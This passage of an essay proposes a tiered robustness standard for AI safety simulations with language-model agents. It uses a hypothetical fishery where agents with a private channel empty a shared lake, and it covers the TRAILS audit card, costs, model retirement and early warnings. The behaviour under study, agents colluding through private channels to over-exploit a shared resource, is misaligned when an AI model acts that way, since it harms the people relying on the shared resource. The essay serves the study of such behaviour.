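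When only one framework shows misbehavior, researchers still have to check the log of attempts to confirm that the agents chose it. A product with a faulty parser could damage the fishery even if its agents did nothing wrong, and the remedy would be to fix the parser.

### Robustness is not realism

Neither framework contains any people, so agreement between them can't support a claim about human society. Bin Tareaf's study shows how unrealistic robust results can be. In a public-goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pool. People typically start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. In the first round, the contributions of eight of eleven models were statistically equivalent to people's. By the tenth round none were, and seven models were giving more than at the start. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve models cooperated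 at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%.

Only the formation of conventions held up when the wording and setup changed. People form conventions too, but the agents formed them between two and 28 times faster than a classical simulation did, even with shuffled names. Bin Tareaf therefore grades this finding as robust but not as transferable to people. All twelve models were open-weight and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

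Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations with language-model agents and found that many studies relied on a much weaker check, judging the simulations only by whether the behavior seemed believable. They recommend operational validity, a standard from classical modeling that requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. If the fishery is supposed to represent a village, researchers have to compare its catches, quotas and collapses with records from real villages.

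Matching the outcome would still not explain it. As *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out, a pattern doesn't identify the rule that produced it, so researchers have to change the suspected cause and measure the effect. A real village and a simulated one might both fish their lakes empty within six months. The real villagers might do so because they distrust one another, and the simulated ones because the model's estimate of how fast fish regrow is wrong. Porting the simulation to a second framework would reproduce both the error and the collapse.

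## A proposed standard for cross-framework robustness

No study can vary everything that might distort a simulation, so researchers need a rule for how much checking each type of claim requires. Ye and colleagues have proposed one for simulations of human social behavior. Their TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) lists what to vary, and researchers use an accompanying audit card to record what they tested and what they may conclude. Most of their proposal would also work for safety simulations, but it doesn't call for running the simulation in a second framework.

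### TRAILS and its audit card

TRAILS separates changes to a simulation's design from changes to how the prompts present the same design:

| Type of change | What researchers can vary | Example from the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Design, agent level | Model, persona content, reasoning, memory | Full history instead of scored retrieval |
| Design, interaction level | Turn structure, available actions, interventions | Fishers act in turn |
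| Design, system level | Environment, number and mix of agents | Ten fishers on a larger lake |
| Representation | Layout, wording, order of instructions, presentation of history | John's persona as bullets instead of prose |

Ye and colleagues ask for more testing as claims get stronger. An exploratory claim suggests a pattern worth studying, and researchers only have to show that the pattern doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A mechanism claim explains why an outcome arises and requires broader tests of the design. A policy claim evaluates an intervention and needs the strongest evidence. The requirement rises further when the stakes are high or the simulation is open-ended.

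To fill in the card, researchers state the claim and decide which of the possible changes have a counterpart in the real situation. Before seeing any results, they register the changes they will test and the criterion the claim has to meet. They then report the results and choose one of four verdicts:

- **Robust:** the claim meets the criterion under every change tested, with enough runs to be confident.
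- **Scope-limited:** the claim holds only under some realistic conditions, for example when all the boats leave at once.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** a choice with no real counterpart, such as the layout of a persona, substantially changes the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive:** the researchers tested too few changes or did too few runs.

Ye and colleagues' audits show why the criterion has to come first. They judged cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents implementation-sensitive because it collapsed when they wrote the persona as bullets. The echo chamber was harder to classify. In their position paper, they called its presence scope-limited because 46% of interactions were between like-minded agents in the least clustered network, compared with about 54% in the other two. In their follow-up, they called the claim inconclusive because a change in the pattern's strength did not show whether it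 had crossed any specified threshold.

The verdict also depends on which changes count as realistic. Ye and colleagues treat the probability that an agent is active in a given round as an implementation detail. But real people differ in how often they post, so another team could reasonably treat sensitivity to this probability as a limit on the claim's scope.

One of the three gaps TRAILS leaves for safety research is event resolution. Downes and colleagues point out that TRAILS has no counterpart to their questions about parsers, retries and failed replies. In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the program enters "defect" if it still can't read a reply after one retry, so a persona format that produced unreadable replies would make agents look selfish. Ye and colleagues log whether each reply was readable, so this is easy to check.

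The second gap is the framework. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) reports that framework design shapes how simulated teams interact and that the effect of team size depends strongly on the simulator.

The third is a required level of agreement, since TRAILS lets researchers choose their own tolerance. A recent check across frameworks illustrates the problem. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that conversations between language models become repetitive. It reruns the experiment in two other frameworks to test whether a minimal simulator had caused this. Average diversity within a run was 0.228 in one and 0.208 in the other, with 12 runs each. Both values are low, which supports the general claim. But given the published intervals, the true values could differ by almost 0.09, so the experiment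 can't establish that the frameworks agree closely.

### Three tiers

A standard for safety simulations could fill these gaps with three tiers, each matched to a type of claim:

| Tier | Required evidence | Pass condition | What researchers may claim if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: "this can happen" | Full specification, complete logs and scripted-agent controls | Scripted agents produce the results the rules imply, and the log traces every counted violation to an agent's own attempt | Nothing about the agents until they fix the fault and repeat the runs |
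| Explanatory: "this is why it happens" | Exploratory evidence, plus changes of turn order, memory rule and resolver, in at least three models | The effect keeps its direction under every change, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | The behavior can happen, and the explanation is unconfirmed or depends on a named setting |
| Deployment: "act on this" | Explanatory evidence, plus an independent port and a preregistered equivalence test | The rates in the two frameworks are equivalent within the registered margin | The explanation, if its direction holds in both frameworks, with a separate rate for each |

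Researchers would apply the explanatory condition to each model separately and name the models that meet it. If the effect disappears in the port, the explanation applies only to the original framework.

For a claim about one company's product, the second framework would be the product's own software.

The deployment tier includes a full specification because papers with policy claims may lack one most often. Downes and colleagues scored how completely papers described their main model call, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven papers with mechanism claims averaged 1.00, and nine with policy claims averaged 0.72. The team did not test the difference statistically, and policy papers tend to describe more complicated systems, which are harder to document.

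### A completed card for the fishery

Suppose John and Kate get a private channel, and researchers want to know whether it makes the lake more likely to collapse. The comparison is a public channel with the same invitation and the same number of messages. All the results are hypothetical, as are Models A, B and C. Before the runs, the researchers fill in the first part of the card:

| Item | Entry |
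|---|---|
| Claim | A private channel between two fishers makes collapse more likely than a public one |
| Tier sought | Deployment |
| Baseline | Simultaneous catches, ten retrieved memories, code that allocates scarce fish at random |
| Realistic change | Fishers act in turn |
| Implementation changes | Full history instead of ten memories; code that rejects any request larger than the remaining stock |
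| Runs | 100 per condition, on Models A, B and C |
| Criterion for the explanation | More collapses with the private channel in every configuration, with a 95% interval above zero |
| Port | Concordia, by a programmer who has not seen the LangGraph original |
| Equivalence test | Collapse rates with each channel within ±10 points, 542 runs per framework and channel, on Model A |
| Not tested | Persona layout, groups of mixed models, runs longer than twelve months |

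The alternative resolver rejects oversized requests instead of rationing them proportionally, because proportional rationing would empty the lake just as random allocation does.

The scripted fishers behave as expected with both channels, and the logs show that the agents did request the catches in the record. The study therefore passes the exploratory tier. Model A then gives these results:

| Configuration | Collapses, public channel | Collapses, private channel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
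|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 of 100 | 62 of 100 | +32 (+19 to +45) |
| Fishers act in turn | 41 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +29 (+16 to +42) |
| Full history | 22 of 100 | 49 of 100 | +27 (+14 to +40) |
| Oversized requests rejected | 24 of 100 | 52 of 100 | +28 (+15 to +41) |

Model B also passes in all four configurations, and its smallest difference is +18 points (+4 to +32). Model C does not pass. Its baseline difference is +3 points (−6 to +12), which is compatible with no effect or a modest one.

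The equivalence test on Model A compares the two frameworks:

| Channel | Collapses, original | Collapses, port | Difference in points (90% interval) | Equivalent within ±10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 163 of 542 | 171 of 542 | +1.5 (−3.1 to +6.1) | Yes |
| Private | 336 of 542 | 276 of 542 | −11.1 (−16.0 to −6.1) | Not shown |

The study fails the deployment tier because the private-channel rates may differ by more than 10 points. Yet the private channel still raises the port's collapse rate by 19 points (+14 to +25), so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the framework. The researchers complete the card:

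| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier passed | Explanatory, for Models A and B |
| Verdict on the direction | Robust for Models A and B within the conditions tested, inconclusive for Model C |
| Verdict on the rate | Implementation-sensitive |
| Permitted claim | With Models A and B, a private channel made collapse more likely in every configuration tested. For Model A this also held in a second framework, where the effect was smaller |
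| Claim not permitted | "Private channels cause collapse in 62% of cases" |
| Next step | Swap components between the two versions to find what changes the rate |

### The cost

Each fisher needs about three model calls a month, one for the catch, one for the messages and one to update memory. With 5 agents and 12 months, that makes

5 × 12 × 3 = 180 calls per run.

The four configurations with two channels each make eight conditions. At 100 runs per condition, one model requires

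8 × 100 × 180 = 144,000 calls.

The whole card takes considerably more:

| Part of the study | Runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted controls | As many as needed | 0 |
| Eight conditions with Model A | 800 | 144,000 |
| The same conditions with Models B and C | 1,600 | 288,000 |
| Equivalence test with Model A | 2,168 | 390,240 |
| Total | 4,568 | 822,240 |

This is an upper limit, because a run that collapses early needs fewer calls. If calls average 3,000 tokens, the study uses about 2.5 billion tokens, so each dollar in the price per million tokens adds roughly $2,500 to the bill. The port also takes a programmer's time. The first docking study took its two programmers 60 hours, and they were adapting an existing program.

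If a small laboratory cannot afford this, it can publish at the exploratory tier with only the original runs, and another group can add the rest. The tiers also let researchers stop early. If scripted agents expose a fault, researchers can avoid running 822,240 calls on a broken simulation.

Almost no one could run an exhaustive audit. TRAILS has eight dimensions for design and five for representation. With only two options for each, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and 100 runs of each would take about 147 million calls per model. Sarangi and colleagues also consider exhaustive sweeps infeasible and recommend choosing runs that can test a specific hypothesis. Ye and colleagues advise researchers to vary whatever is most likely to affect the claim and to list what they left out. For the fishery, persona layout is the most important omission because it had a large effect in the prisoner's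 dilemma. Adding it would take two more conditions, or 36,000 calls per model.

### Models that disappear

A provider may retire a model before anyone can repeat the study. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the models used in 34.3% of these papers. For 1,348 papers, they had shut down every closed model used. Authors gave an exact version in only 14.0% of their mentions of closed models, so people trying to repeat a study often can't tell which version they need.

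Models are available for less time than they used to be. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites reports that a model's typical life has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled six models for shutdown on October 23, 2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, which had sustained the GovSim fishery in every run of an earlier reproduction.

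Some studies become impossible to rerun in full even sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an audit of its own experiment, which found that ten of the fifteen models it named had become unavailable within about three months. The raw outputs survived, so other researchers can still check the analysis.

Given these facts, the standard would still require a port, but researchers would have to run it while the model is available and include at least one model with downloadable weights. Once a closed model is gone, researchers can still use its recorded replies to test a new port's software, but they can't find out how the model would have answered a different prompt, so they can only describe how it behaved while it was available.

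### Ports that share a mistake

Two programs can agree because both are wrong in the same way. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to each write the same missile-defense program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. On a million test inputs, at least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and using different coding systems or programming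 languages did not prevent them.

A coding agent could write a fishery port quickly, but if the specification leaves unclear whether exactly 5 tons counts as a "collapse", two agents may make the same wrong guess. Ports that aren't fully independent are less informative, but they are still useful. When Ron and colleagues combined three programs by majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

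Shared code is more dangerous than a shared specification, because comparing two programs can't reveal a wrong value that both import. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes such a case in a satellite catalog, where two supposedly separate checks used the same table of status codes. The investigators had to return to the original records to find the errors.

Using one scoring program for both frameworks carries this risk, so the researchers should also score a sample of runs by hand, directly from the agents' replies. They should work out the scripted tests' expected results by hand too, instead of taking them from the original program. For the deployment tier, a port would count as independent only if a second programmer wrote it and it shared no simulation code with the original.

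### When to publish a warning early

A standard that blocked publication until a study passed the deployment tier would sometimes do more harm than the artifacts it prevented. Porting a simulation and completing several thousand runs may take months, and if the original finding is true, companies could deploy many vulnerable systems in the meantime.

A simple calculation shows how the two risks compare. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm from staying silent about a real hazard and F the harm from a false alarm. Publishing is the better choice if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

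p > F / (F + H).

If missing the hazard would be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, publication makes sense once the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Few exploratory studies with clean scripted controls would fall below that.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action recommended. Companies can search their logs for private messages between agents with little effort, but withdrawing a product is expensive and may achieve nothing if the real cause is a faulty parser. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to respond to a true one. Anyone issuing an early warning should therefore recommend low-effort checks first, unless the potential harm is severe enough to justify stronger action.

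It should also give its tier in the abstract, since some people will read only that. For the hypothetical fishery, the warning could read: "Exploratory finding. Five copies of Model A emptied a simulated lake in 62 of 100 runs when two had a private channel, and in 30 of 100 when the channel was public. Scripted agents behaved as expected. We have not yet varied the software or tested a second framework." The authors should add a date for the next round of tests and publish those results even if the effect disappears.

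Medicine has a precedent for stating the strength of evidence next to a finding. The GRADE system rates how certain a conclusion is and lowers the rating for problems such as imprecise or inconsistent results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) applies GRADE to five claims about language-model agents. Two were rated "moderate" and three "very low", including a claim that self-criticism improves an agent's plans by about 20%. All five claims remain in print, and readers can see which ones need more work.

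A finding that agents are safe should meet a stricter standard than a warning that they are not. If a study reports that agents do not collude, a company may remove safeguards because of it, so the claim should pass the deployment tier before anyone relies on it. Even then, two frameworks can share a bias. The comparison of multi-party frameworks found that disagreement, tension and breakdowns in coordination were muted in all of them. If agents share a lake peacefully in both LangGraph and Concordia, they could simply be too polite in both.

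### What each group would have to do

Journals and conferences would require the card with every submission and check that the abstract's claims are no stronger than the tier allows. They could review the plan before the runs so that authors commit to a margin in advance, and they could publish failed ports as readily as successful ones.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Authors would list their safety claims, describe exactly what they tested and report the uncertainty of every number. Accepted papers would carry a visible label, and authors who misused the system could face rejection.

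Their proposal also covers simulations that are too dangerous to publish in full, such as those with working cyberattacks. A confidential panel would examine the material, and authors who couldn't share it even with the panel could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The panel would start with at most five papers per conference, so most simulation studies would have to rely on public material, which should be no obstacle for a fishery simulation.

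Framework developers would make the tests easier to run. Sarangi and colleagues' SiliSocS already saves each run's full configuration, random seeds, actions and event log, and lets users replace the memory, scheduler or resolver. Other frameworks would need the same functions, along with a record of the final prompt and a way to substitute scripted agents for the model. Developers should also announce changes to defaults, because an update could alter a simulation even when the researcher's code stays the same. Researchers would have to record which version of the framework they used. Downes and colleagues could score 17 papers on their use of an outside framework, and none fully specified the framework's version and role.

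Evaluators, including government institutes and companies' own safety teams, would maintain tested ports of common simulations so that new studies don't have to start from scratch. They could then routinely run new models in two frameworks. Li and colleagues, who cataloged 40 safety benchmarks for agents, report that robustness remains almost entirely untested. Evaluators would also publish attempted and completed violations separately, and state the tier with every pass or fail result.
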